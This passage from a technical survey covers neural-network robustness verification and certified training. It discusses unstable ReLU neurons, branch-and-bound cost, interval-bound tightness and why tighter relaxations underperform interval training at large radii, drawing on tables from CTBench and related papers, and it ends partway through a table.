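With $k$ unstable ReLU neurons, there are $2^k$ combinations of cases. Once a verifier has fixed the case for every unstable neuron, the network is affine and easy to verify. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) states that if each unstable neuron has up to $K$ linear pieces ($K = 2$ for ReLUs), an exact method that distinguishes the pieces may have to bound on the order of $K^k$ subproblems in the worst case.

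Splitting the cube of images instead of the neurons doesn't avoid the problem. Halving the range of one pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image leaves the other 3,071 at their full range. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), which introduced the verifier used in CTBench, notes that splitting ReLUs is far more efficient than splitting the input when the input has many dimensions.

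Branch and bound usually needs far fewer than $2^k$ cases, mainly because it can stop early. Once the lower bound for a partial combination is positive, the verifier skips every case that extends it. If ten splits are enough on every branch, it never has to split the remaining unstable neurons, however many there are.

Splits also stabilise other neurons, because a neuron that is unstable over the whole cube can be stable on the part where other neurons are in a given state. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) exploits this. Both effects helped in the earlier example $z = 0.4 + \text{ReLU}(s) - \text{ReLU}(s-1)$, where one split was enough although two unstable neurons allow four combinations.

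The verifier can stop early when an image's true minimum score difference is large, because the proof can then tolerate loose bounds on many neurons. An image close to the decision boundary needs nearly exact bounds, and the verifier may have to split most of the neurons that affect the score difference. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) describes the difficulty of a verification problem by four quantities: the share of unstable neurons, the margin by which the network is robust, the looseness of the network's interval bounds, and the number of affine functions needed to approximate that margin over the cube.

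### How the count changes when training adapts to the radius

Certified training at a larger radius can move neurons away from zero, so the number of unstable neurons might rise or fall from one trained network to the next. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, measured this for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's convex outer adversarial polytope. They computed the share of unstable neurons at each epoch, averaged over images, and summed the shares over all epochs.

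Their main controlled dataset consists of points on two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, classified by which sphere they are on. The distance between the spheres is the margin between the classes, which can't be adjusted in a natural dataset. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 500 of these points, and also trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Most of these experiments used ℓ2 balls, but they repeated the tests of radius and margin on the spheres with ℓ∞ cubes.

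The number of unstable neurons rose with the radius on all three datasets, and on the spheres it also rose as the margin shrank. It rose too with what De Bartolomeis and colleagues call alignment, meaning how closely the allowed changes can point along the shortest path to the decision boundary. To vary alignment without changing the radius, they restricted the attacker to $k$ random perpendicular directions. A larger $k$ makes it more likely that one of the directions points towards the boundary, and it produced more unstable neurons.

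De Bartolomeis and colleagues suggest that a large radius or a small margin forces the network to learn a more complicated boundary. Such a boundary needs more linear pieces, and the training points lie close to the places where the pieces meet, so more neurons can switch state. They also expect unstable neurons to contribute to the accuracy gap between certified and adversarial training, because looser bounds regularise more strongly. But they say nobody can verify this by changing only the number of unstable neurons.

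These results support the claim that large radii produce more unstable neurons even after training has adapted, but they don't settle it for current methods, which train on interval bounds. The totals also cover all of training, including the period when ε was still rising, so they don't directly describe the finished networks that a verifier checks.

### Counts in networks trained with interval bounds

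Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons in the trained CTBench networks. For each image, they sampled 50 perturbations from a normal distribution, clipped them to the allowed range, and counted the neurons that changed state. Every neuron found this way is unstable, so the result is a lower estimate. It may be well below the true share, because 50 random points in a 3,072-dimensional cube are unlikely to come near the corner that moves a particular neuron furthest. Interval bounds give an upper estimate, because they count every neuron that might be unstable.

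The table shows both estimates for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and the certified accuracy of the same networks under three verifiers. Two of the training methods are new here. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, and STAPS combines TAPS with the smaller boxes of SABR.

| Training method | Unstable, sampled (%) | Unstable, intervals (%) | Certified by IBP (%) | Certified by CROWN-IBP (%) | Certified by branch and bound (%) | Adversarial (%) |
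|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 | 57.28 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 | 62.62 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 | 66.09 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

Mao and colleagues describe the two estimates as very close for certified networks. That is fair for IBP, but for SABR and MTL-IBP the upper estimate is more than twice the lower one.

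All the percentages are small, but CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10, so even the lower estimate for MTL-IBP means about 3,500 unstable neurons on an average image. The worst-case number of combinations, $2^{3500}$, has more than a thousand digits. Yet the verifier, with 1,000 seconds per image, left only about 3% of the test images undecided. The worst case therefore predicts the actual running time poorly, and most unstable neurons in these networks must have too little effect on the scores to need splitting.

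The number of unstable neurons roughly tracks how hard a network is to verify. The IBP network has the fewest and leaves 0.11% of images undecided, while MTL-IBP has the most and leaves 3.28%. But the number evidently isn't enough to predict the difficulty. CROWN-IBP and TAPS have almost the same upper estimate, 1.69% and 1.68%, yet interval bounds certify 49.92% of images for CROWN-IBP and 28.22% for TAPS, and branch and bound leaves 0.17% and 1.35% undecided.

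On MNIST, Mao and colleagues also compared networks trained at 0.1 and 0.3, testing each at both radii. When tested at their own training radius, certified networks consistently had fewer unstable neurons than adversarially trained ones. At 0.1, IBP had about a third as many as EDAC, an adversarial training method. Ordinary training produced the most. A network with fewer unstable neurons is easier to verify, but training at the larger radius did not always reduce their share further. Mao and colleagues report consistent results on CIFAR-10.

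### Training for stability directly

If unstable neurons make proofs expensive, training can penalise them explicitly. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, did this with a loss that adds the following term for each neuron:

$$-\tanh(1 + lu).$$

The product $lu$ is negative for an unstable neuron and positive for a stable one with nonzero bounds. The tanh loss term is close to 1 for a badly unstable neuron and close to −1 for a very stable one. It depends on the same product as the area of the triangle, $-lu/2$, so lowering it also tightens the linear relaxation. However, a neuron whose interval extends far on both sides of zero gets almost no gradient, because tanh is nearly flat far from zero. This may make the loss less effective at large radii.

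Xiao and colleagues found that making the weights sparse alone made some intractable verification problems tractable. Adding the stability loss made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. This speedup is useful but small compared with the exponential worst case. If each unstable neuron doubled the work, stabilising four would make verification 16 times faster.

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses a different penalty, based on the slope $s = u/(u-l)$ of the triangle's upper edge:

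$$1 - \tanh\big(2(1-s)^2\big).$$

The penalty is smallest when $s$ is close to zero, so it pushes unstable neurons towards the inactive side. The training radii were 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on the other datasets, so the experiments don't show whether the penalty helps at large radii.

Tsay trained networks that approximate a function inside a larger optimisation problem, penalising unstable neurons, wide bounds and the gap left by the linear relaxation. The penalties cut the time needed to find an exact solution by up to four orders of magnitude, with competitive accuracy. This is good evidence that training can make a network much easier to search. But these networks perform regression over a fixed input range, so they don't have to keep classes apart while an attacker changes every pixel, as a large-radius classifier does.

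Stability losses might also reduce over-regularisation, which constrains a network more than robustness requires. In *Improve Certified Training with Signal-to-Noise Ratio Loss to Decrease Neuron Variance*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with losses based on the signal-to-noise ratio, designed to lower neuron variance and increase stability. They report better results than existing methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also found that neuron variance was related to robustness in adversarial training, which involves no verifier. If that relation is causal, some of the pressure towards stability may help against attacks as well as reduce the computation needed for proofs.

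### The conjecture about large radii

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) found that a tight relaxation trained well at small radii but fell behind plain IBP at large ones. They speculate that a large radius creates many more unstable neurons, which makes certification exponentially harder, and that the network therefore needs strong regularisation to remain certifiable, even though robustness itself might not require it.

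Balauca and colleagues start their argument from the failure of a simpler remedy, L1 regularisation. It penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which narrows intervals because interval widths depend on $|W|$. They point out that the CTBench tuning had already covered this penalty for MTL-IBP. In that benchmark, the best setting at 8/255 was no L1 penalty for every certified training method. For IBP, even the smallest penalty lowered certified accuracy at 8/255 from 35.28% to 34.36%, whereas at 2/255 the same penalty raised it from 55.45% to 55.99%. If large radii only required smaller weights, a stronger penalty should have helped, so IBP must constrain the network in some way that shrinking the weights does not reproduce.

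The conjecture's first step is that large radii create more unstable neurons. This is certain for a fixed network. For networks trained separately at each radius, measurements by De Bartolomeis and colleagues support it, but they use a different relaxation and mostly a different threat model. Balauca and colleagues base their argument on accuracies, without giving counts of unstable neurons.

Evidence for the exponential growth in difficulty is weaker. CTBench reports how long it took to verify each network. On MNIST, verification took 6 to 15 times as long at a radius of 0.3 as at 0.1, depending on the training method. On CIFAR-10, the time fell by a factor of 2 to 10 from 2/255 to 8/255. This second comparison is rough, because the runs used different GPUs and the networks at 8/255 misclassify about half the images without any attack, which leaves fewer to verify. Still, finished networks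 at 8/255 are plainly not exponentially harder to verify than those at 2/255. This is consistent with the conjecture, which predicts that training will have suppressed the difficulty while reducing accuracy, but it means that verification times for finished networks can't confirm the exponential growth.

A better test would hold one network fixed, raise the radius, and record the number of unstable neurons and the number of cases that branch and bound needs for images that remain robust. That would show how fast proofs get harder before training adapts the network to the larger radius.

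The last step, that the extra regularisation is unnecessary for robustness, is the hardest to test. De Palma's PGD-trained networks at 8/255 withstood attacks on many images but yielded no proofs. That result is consistent with this step, but nobody knows how many of those images are truly robust. Even if all of them are, any training change that removes unstable neurons also changes the decision boundary and the size of the score differences, so any of the three could cause a loss of accuracy. De Bartolomeis and colleagues met the same obstacle.

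## What interval training does to weights and activations

Training on interval bounds constrains a network in a way that an L1 penalty does not reproduce. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller et al., 2023) explains much of this constraint by the signs of the weights. Interval bounds on a linear network are exact only if no two paths between the same input and output cancel, and training on these bounds pushes networks towards weights with little cancellation.

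### Propagation tightness

For a given cube of inputs, the optimal box is the smallest box that contains every output the network can produce. IBP computes a second box, which contains the optimal one and is usually larger. Propagation tightness is the ratio of their widths for each output:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{width of the optimal box}}{\text{width of the IBP box}}.$$

τ lies between 0 and 1. If τ is 1 for all the score differences, IBP certifies every robust image. If τ is 0.01, the intervals are 100 times too wide.

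For a linear network with two layers, $z = W_2 W_1 x$, the true width depends on $|W_2 W_1|$ and the IBP width on $|W_2||W_1|$, as explained earlier. The radius appears in both and cancels. Writing $k$ for a hidden neuron on the path from input $j$ to output $i$, this gives

$$\tau_i = \frac{\sum_j \big|\sum_k (W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\big|}{\sum_j \sum_k \big|(W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\big|}.$$

When both neurons were active in the earlier two-neuron network, the true half-width was 2ε and the IBP half-width was 4ε, so the tightness was 1/2.

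Multiplying a layer's weights by a constant doesn't change τ either. Tightness is therefore different from interval width, which Shi and colleagues penalised. A network's intervals can be exact even if they are wide, and narrow intervals can consist almost entirely of values that no allowed perturbation produces.

In a ReLU network, active neurons behave linearly and inactive ones output zero. Mao, Müller and colleagues therefore define a local tightness by applying the formula to the neurons that are active on the unperturbed image. It is exact for radii too small to make any neuron unstable, and an approximation for larger ones. They compared it with exact values on small networks. On MNIST, with a training radius of 0.05, the mean error was at most 0.5% up to that radius and 2.2% at 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the approximation overestimated the tightness of an IBP-trained network by about 1.2%.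 They say the CIFAR-10 error stays low even at large radii, but their example is a radius of 0.01, which they wrongly describe as above 8/255 (about 0.031). The approximation may therefore be less accurate at 8/255 than they suggest.

### The sign condition

A two-layer linear network has τ = 1 for every input box exactly when, for each output $i$ and input $j$, no two of the products $(W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}$ across hidden units $k$ have opposite signs. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, as do some others.

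The sign condition is still very strict. Four paths connect two inputs to two outputs through any one hidden neuron, and together they use each of the four weights on them twice. If those weights are all nonzero, the product of the four path values is a positive square. Under the sign condition, each path has the same sign as the matching entry of $W_2W_1$, so the product of those four entries must also be positive, and any three of their signs determine the fourth. In a $d \times d$ matrix, only $2d-1$ of the $d^2$ signs are therefore free, or 19 out of 100 when $d$ is 10.

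For images, this means that if brightening one pixel raises one output and lowers another, brightening any other pixel must also move those two outputs in opposite directions. A classifier would normally need some pixels that count towards two classes at once and others that distinguish between them.

Zero weights can prevent cancellation between paths. If each hidden neuron passes on a single input, and no two pass on the same one, only one path connects each input to each output, so nothing can cancel and the second-layer weights can have any signs. But this arrangement needs as many hidden neurons as inputs. With more than two layers, cancellation is harder to avoid because more paths have to agree in sign.

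### Width, depth and initialisation

Random weights violate the condition badly. For a hidden layer of $n$ neurons with independent Gaussian weights centred on zero, Mao, Müller and colleagues derive the ratio of the expected widths:

$$\tau(n) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n}{2}\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}}.$$

The factor of √n arises for the same reason that interval widths explode at initialisation. With 500 neurons, about the size of CNN7's last hidden layer, the ratio is 0.056.

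Each further pair of layers multiplies tightness by another factor of this kind, so tightness falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. A six-layer linear network with at least 500 neurons in every hidden layer has a tightness below 0.0002 at initialization. In a wide two-layer ReLU network, tightness is higher by a factor of √2 because about half of the neurons are inactive, leaving fewer paths that can cancel each other.

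These results do not depend on the variance of the weights. Shi and colleagues' initialisation, which keeps interval widths constant from layer to layer, therefore cannot make the bounds tighter in this sense, and tightness has to come from training.

Mao, Müller and colleagues prove that IBP training increases tightness in deep linear networks under two assumptions. They show that a small gradient descent step on the excess of the interval loss over the ordinary loss never lowers tightness, to first order. They assume that tightness is the same for every pair of input and output, and that a change in the weights affects the IBP widths proportionally much more than the true widths. Real networks need not satisfy either assumption. The theorem also doesn't establish how much tightness increases, or that it increases more at a larger radius; the evidence for that is experimental.

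Another theorem shows why narrow layers are a problem even after training. Suppose the data have $d$ coordinates but lie in a subspace of only $k$ dimensions. A linear network can compress each data point to $k$ numbers and restore it perfectly, but it widens boxes. If the subspace is random and $d$ is very large, the restored box is about $2k/\pi$ times as wide as the original under IBP. Even the optimal box is about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$ times as wide when $k$ is large. For $k = 100$, these factors are 64 and 8. A layer with all $d$ neurons avoids the problem by passing the data on unchanged. The theorem covers only linear maps and random subspaces, but it suggests that IBP needs much wider layers than ordinary training does.

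### Tightness in trained networks

To measure the effect of the radius, Mao, Müller and colleagues trained a three-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05 (almost 13/255). Tightness rose with the radius to 0.98 under IBP and SABR, but barely changed under PGD. The high tightness came with much lower natural accuracy and, at radii up to 0.005 (about 1.3/255), lower certified accuracy. From 0.01 (about 2.6/255) upwards, the networks trained with interval bounds had the higher certified accuracy, because the gain in provability outweighed the loss of accuracy.

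They also compared five training methods on a four-layer network, including COLT, a certified training method that uses no interval bounds, and IBP-R, which adds interval bounds to adversarial training as a weak regulariser.

| Method | Tightness, 2/255 | Natural (%) | Certified (%) | Tightness, 8/255 | Natural (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2 | – | 0.007 | 69.3 | – |
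| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At both radii, natural accuracy falls as tightness rises. At 2/255, the network with the highest certified accuracy has a tightness of 0.033, so its intervals are about 30 times too wide and the verifier must compute tighter bounds. At 8/255, the two networks with nearly exact intervals have the highest certified accuracy, by about three points. This reversal is too large to dismiss, but small differences in the table mean little because the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

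Comparisons between methods can't show that tightness itself reduces accuracy, because the methods also differ in other ways. An experiment with SABR comes closer, because it varied only the size of the propagated box. At 2/255, shrinking the box greatly reduced tightness, and it improved both natural and certified accuracy until the box reached 0.4 times the full radius, where tightness fell below 0.5. In a similar experiment at several radii, tightness depended mainly on the size of the propagated box and hardly at all on the radius of the attack. A large radius therefore need not make a network tight unless the training method propagates a large box.

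### What wider and deeper networks gain

In theory, added depth should do more harm than added width, and experiments support this. Mao, Müller and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share peaked at seven layers and then dropped, even though more layers should make the training set easier to fit. Tightness fell as depth increased to seven layers and rose again beyond that, which suggests that keeping the bounds usable took up more of the deeper networks' capacity. Widening CNN7 from half to 16 times its usual width gave steady but diminishing improvements and gradually reduced tightness.

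Doubling the width of CNN7 on CIFAR-10 changed certified accuracy on test images only slightly. At 2/255, it rose from 55.85% to 56.18% with IBP, from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. At 8/255, it rose from 34.12% to 34.95% with SABR but fell from 34.17% to 33.98% with IBP. Mao, Müller and colleagues state that extra width helped in all settings, but this last case is an exception. Most of these changes are no larger than the half-point standard deviation that Kaulen and colleagues found between random seeds. Width mattered much more for networks that were too narrow. On MNIST at 0.1, widening a fully connected network from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%.

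So a wider network is worth having, but doubling the width of CNN7 does little for the gap at 8/255.

### Inactive neurons

IBP training tends to switch neurons off, which should also raise tightness because fewer active neurons mean fewer paths that could cancel. But this can't explain most of the increase. In the random linear model, keeping a share $p$ of the neurons multiplies tightness by $1/\sqrt{p}$. Shi and colleagues' 8/255 network had 24% of its neurons active, which would double tightness for each pair of layers, or multiply it by about eight over six layers. Training raises tightness from far below 0.01 to above 0.9, so the remaining weights must change too.

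In CTBench, Mao and colleagues measured model utilisation, the share of neurons that are active on unperturbed images. Ordinary training gives 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active neurons than IBP but higher natural and certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues had expected the better certified methods to keep more neurons active than IBP, but a sparse network can evidently perform well if the task is easy enough.

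At a radius of 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than at 0.1, while IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training kept more neurons active at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods did. Mao and colleagues conclude that current methods have not solved the problem of neuron utilisation, especially at large radii. They suggest better warm-up, because neurons that die during training are hard to revive. However, these findings are correlations across trained networks, and nobody has shown that forcing more neurons to stay active at 8/255 would raise accuracy.

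### How much regularisation each radius needs

CTBench also compares tightness with certified accuracy across training methods, using tightness as a measure of regularisation strength. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness always have higher certified accuracy, and the best networks have a tightness close to zero. At the large radii, all the networks are much tighter. The network with the highest certified accuracy there isn't always the least tight, and networks with similar tightness can differ considerably in certified accuracy.

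Mao and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reducing regularisation cleverly is crucial "especially for large radii". They are more careful in their detailed discussion, where they say that reducing it helps more at small radii, and that reducing it in the wrong way can lower certified accuracy, especially at large ones. The two statements are compatible if the emphasis is on "cleverly". At 2/255 almost any reduction helps, because branch and bound can handle loose intervals. At 8/255 most of the regularisation is needed to keep the network provable, so a method has to remove only the unnecessary part.

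Tuned settings are also closer to pure interval training at the larger radius. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, CTBench's best weight on the interval loss was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. SABR's best box radius was 0.1 times the training radius at 2/255 and 0.7 times at 8/255. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), which introduced MTL-IBP, reports similar weights from separate tuning, between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255 and about 0.5 at 8/255.

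### Why smaller weights are not enough

The CTBench tuning found no benefit from an L1 penalty at 8/255. For MTL-IBP, the best penalty weight fell from $3 \times 10^{-6}$ at 2/255 to zero at 8/255, while the weight on the interval loss rose fiftyfold. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the L1 weight jointly with the other settings, using a more powerful search, but their best certified accuracy at 8/255 was no higher.

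Shrinking all the weights uniformly has almost no effect on which images IBP certifies. In CNN7's hidden layers, batch normalisation cancels any uniform scaling of the weights, so halving them barely changes the network's outputs or interval bounds. The last layer has no batch normalisation, but halving its weights and biases halves both the score differences and the widths of their intervals, so IBP certifies exactly the same images as before.

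An L1 penalty can therefore help only by changing the relative sizes of weights, mostly by pushing some of them to zero. This sometimes tightens the bounds. In the two-neuron network, on inputs where both neurons are active, $x_1$ reaches the output along two paths that cancel. Deleting both of its connections leaves the score difference unchanged on those inputs, raises tightness from 1/2 to 1 and lowers the L1 penalty. But deleting connections that the network needs changes what it computes. The L1 penalty on a weight is also the same whether its paths cancel others or agree with them, so the penalty doesn't favor signs that agree. The interval loss does favor them, because cancelling paths widen the intervals without raising the score difference.

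CTBench used the L1 penalty mainly to reduce overfitting, increasing it until training and validation accuracy roughly matched. The best value at 8/255 was zero, which suggests that overfitting is not the problem at that radius. Balauca and colleagues likewise attribute the low natural accuracy of IBP-based methods to severe regularisation, which limits the network's effective capacity. If so, adding an L1 penalty would restrict the network further and lower its natural accuracy even more.

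### What the constraint costs in principle

Even if interval training uses up capacity, every accurate classifier has an interval-certifiable network. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) prove this in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded domain, and any error δ above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ, and its interval bounds on every box in the domain are within δ of the function's true range on that box. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to other activation functions.

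The theorem applies to large radii as well as small ones. If a continuous classifier is robust at 8/255 with some margin, there is a ReLU network that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify. But the theorem doesn't bound the network's size or guarantee that gradient descent would find it. It rules out the explanation that accuracy at 8/255 is low because interval arithmetic makes high accuracy impossible, but it leaves open whether a network of CNN7's size could do much better.

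Other theorems show that the error δ can't always be zero. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) considers a ReLU network that gives the same output for several different inputs. The smallest box around those inputs contains a smaller box whose interval bounds still include the shared output, even if no point in the smaller box produces it. For example, if a network outputs 0 at −1 and 1 and a positive value everywhere in between, then on some interval strictly between −1 and 1, the IBP bounds still include 0.

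This holds for every feed-forward ReLU network, trained or not. It doesn't contradict the result of Baader and colleagues, because the smaller box may be almost as large as the original, which would make the error small. We can infer little from it alone about how much accuracy a trained network has to lose.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies which continuous piecewise linear functions a finite ReLU network can represent so that a given relaxation is exact on every box. For functions of one input, interval bounds allow this for all monotone functions and no others. The linear bounds of DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation also allow it for convex functions. The triangle relaxation is exact for exponentially more networks than DeepPoly when they represent the same convex function.

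With several inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on very simple functions. One is the larger of two numbers, which a single ReLU can compute:

$$\max(x, y) = y + \text{ReLU}(x - y).$$

Suppose $x$ and $y$ both lie between 0 and 1, so the true maximum of the output is 1. IBP adds the maximum of $y$ to the maximum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$ and gets 2. The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by $(x - y + 1)/2$, so the output is at most $(x + y + 1)/2$, whose maximum is 1.5. Splitting on the sign of $x - y$ gives the exact maximum. A different network might reduce the error, but by the theorem, no finite network removes it on every box, for any relaxation that treats neurons one at a time.

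Networks need functions like this whenever either of two features is enough evidence for a class. In the example, the error is proportional to the size of the box. If both inputs have the same centre and half-width $r$, the error is $2r$ for IBP and $r$ for the triangle relaxation. In a fixed network, increasing the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 would make the error four times as large. However, the theorem concerns exact bounds on all boxes, while a certified classifier only needs positive lower bounds on its score differences, around real images and at one radius, so it can tolerate errors smaller than its margins. The theorem therefore identifies a source of loose bounds in trained networks but doesn't put an upper limit on their certified accuracy.

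Multi-neuron relaxations bound groups of ReLUs jointly. With them, a network with a single hidden layer can represent every piecewise linear function of one input exactly. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) describes a version that computes the tightest convex set for a group of up to $k$ neurons per layer and uses the triangle relaxation for the rest. If no layer has more than $k$ neurons, this is the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation possible. CNN7's convolutional layers have tens of thousands of neurons, so a group can cover only a tiny part of each. CTBench's verifier combines multi-neuron relaxations with branch and bound, but the training methods CTBench compares do not use these relaxations. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* suggests that training might also need more precise methods.

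## Why tighter bounds lose their advantage at large radii

Networks trained with tighter relaxations often end up with lower certified accuracy than networks trained with plain intervals. This is surprising because a tighter relaxation overestimates the worst case by less, so training with it should distort the network less and reduce its accuracy less. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause in the shape of the training loss.

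### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same networks with five relaxations and certified each with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness separately, on a normally trained MNIST network. For each relaxation, they plotted the percentage of certified images against the radius and took the area under the curve. Divided by 100, this area is roughly the average radius up to which the relaxation certifies an image.

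| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified, MNIST at 0.3 (%) | Certified, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory |

hBox treats affine layers and stable ReLUs exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. DeepZ encloses each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines and gives the same bounds as Wong and Kolter's polytope. IBP had the highest certified accuracy in five of the six combinations of dataset and network that Jovanović and colleagues tested, and came within a point of the best in the sixth. All these tests used large radii, 0.3 for the greyscale datasets and 8/255 for the colour ones.

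The hBox result on MNIST shows that gradient descent failed to find better weights that existed. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. It would therefore certify at least 86.8% of images for the IBP-trained network, but training with hBox produced a network with only 83.7% certified accuracy.

### Jumps in the loss

One reason is that some relaxations make the loss discontinuous in the weights. Balauca and colleagues illustrate this with the one-neuron network $y = \text{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$, where $x$ lies in [−1, 1] and $w$ is the only weight. The neuron's input $x + w$ lies in $[w-1, w+1]$, so the neuron is unstable for $w$ between −1 and 1.

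DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, bounds an unstable ReLU from below by one of two lines, 0 or $v$. It uses whichever leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines, which means 0 if $w \le 0$ and $v$ if $w > 0$. The lower bound on $y$ is therefore

$$\ell(w) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \le 0 \\ w & \text{if } w > 0. \end{cases}$$

As $w$ rises past zero, DeepPoly's lower bound on $y$ drops from 1 to 0. The true minimum of $y$ stays at 1 until $w$ reaches 1, and IBP computes it exactly. So DeepPoly is looser than IBP for $w$ between 0 and 1, although it is usually much tighter on whole networks.

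Suppose we minimise $\ell$ by gradient descent, starting from $w = 0.5$. The slope is 1, so gradient descent lowers $w$ and the bound falls towards 0. If a step takes $w$ below zero, the bound jumps to 1 and the slope becomes zero, so gradient descent cannot move $w$ back.

If $x$ ranges over $[-r, r]$ instead, the jump has height $r$, so increasing $r$ from 2/255 to 8/255 would make the jump four times as high.

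hBox has jumps too, at the point where a neuron changes from unstable to active and the relaxation switches from an interval to the exact value. IBP and DeepZ have none. During training, Jovanović and colleagues found that hBox's loss was most discontinuous early on, when many neurons were changing state. CROWN's loss was discontinuous later on, because more neurons stayed unstable.

One experiment isolated the effect of jumps in the bounds by loosening IBP in two ways. The first version widened every interval by a constant ω on each side before each ReLU. The second widened it by an amount between 0 and ω that jumped repeatedly as the bounds changed, which made it strictly tighter than the first but discontinuous. On MNIST with ω = 2, the continuous version certified 73.4% of images. The discontinuous version certified 78.3% with few jumps but only 24.9% with 300 times as many. So jumps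 can outweigh an advantage in tightness, at least when they are very frequent. When ω was small, the jumps did little harm.

### Sensitivity and smoothness

DeepZ performs badly even though its loss is continuous. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to what they call sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ along the gradient and examine how complicated the output bounds are as functions of δ. For IBP, the bounds are piecewise linear. DeepZ and CROWN use the slope $u/(u-l)$ at each unstable neuron, where the numerator and denominator both depend on the weights. Adding many such fractions gives a ratio of high-degree polynomials, which can have many local optima. With three affine layers of 100 neurons each, the degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case. In one test, DeepZ gave a better bound than IBP at every δ, but gradient descent on DeepZ got stuck and ended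 with a worse bound than gradient descent on IBP.

For CROWN and DeepZ, these difficulties arise only at unstable neurons. In a fixed network, a larger radius makes more neurons unstable, so it should also make the loss harder to optimise. This would explain why the radius matters, but Jovanović and colleagues did not test this explanation at small radii.

In attempts to repair the relaxations, fixing one property usually damaged another. For instance, always using $v$ as CROWN's lower line removes the switch between lines, but it creates a new jump at the point where a neuron becomes inactive. Removing that jump makes the bound much looser. None of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP.

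Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, also published in 2021, reached a similar diagnosis by another route. A linear relaxation bounds each output from above by a linear function $g \cdot x' + b$, whose maximum over the cube is

$$g \cdot x + \epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 + b .$$

Lee and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much the gradient of the loss can change from one training step to the next. One term in this limit is proportional to ε and to how strongly $g$ depends on the weights. The term is zero for IBP, which is the special case with $g = 0$. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theorem assumes a smoothly varying $b$, so it does not cover discontinuous relaxations such as CROWN.

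Lee and colleagues took measurements that don't depend on the theorem, training on CIFAR-10 up to a radius of 8/255. At the start of the ramp-up, the training loss was 1.64 for IBP, 1.20 for CROWN-IBP and 0.85 for Wong and Kolter's method. By the end, IBP had the lowest loss. Its loss also varied much less along the gradient direction throughout training. Lee and colleagues suggest that the tighter methods settle early into weights suited to a small radius, and that the greater variation in their loss prevents them from moving to better weights as the radius grows.

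### The reversal with radius

Lee and colleagues also trained a small CIFAR-10 network at five radii. The table shows their verified errors as certified accuracies, with each method again verified using its own bound.

| Radius | IBP (%) | CROWN-IBP (%) | Wong and Kolter (%) | Lee and colleagues' method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
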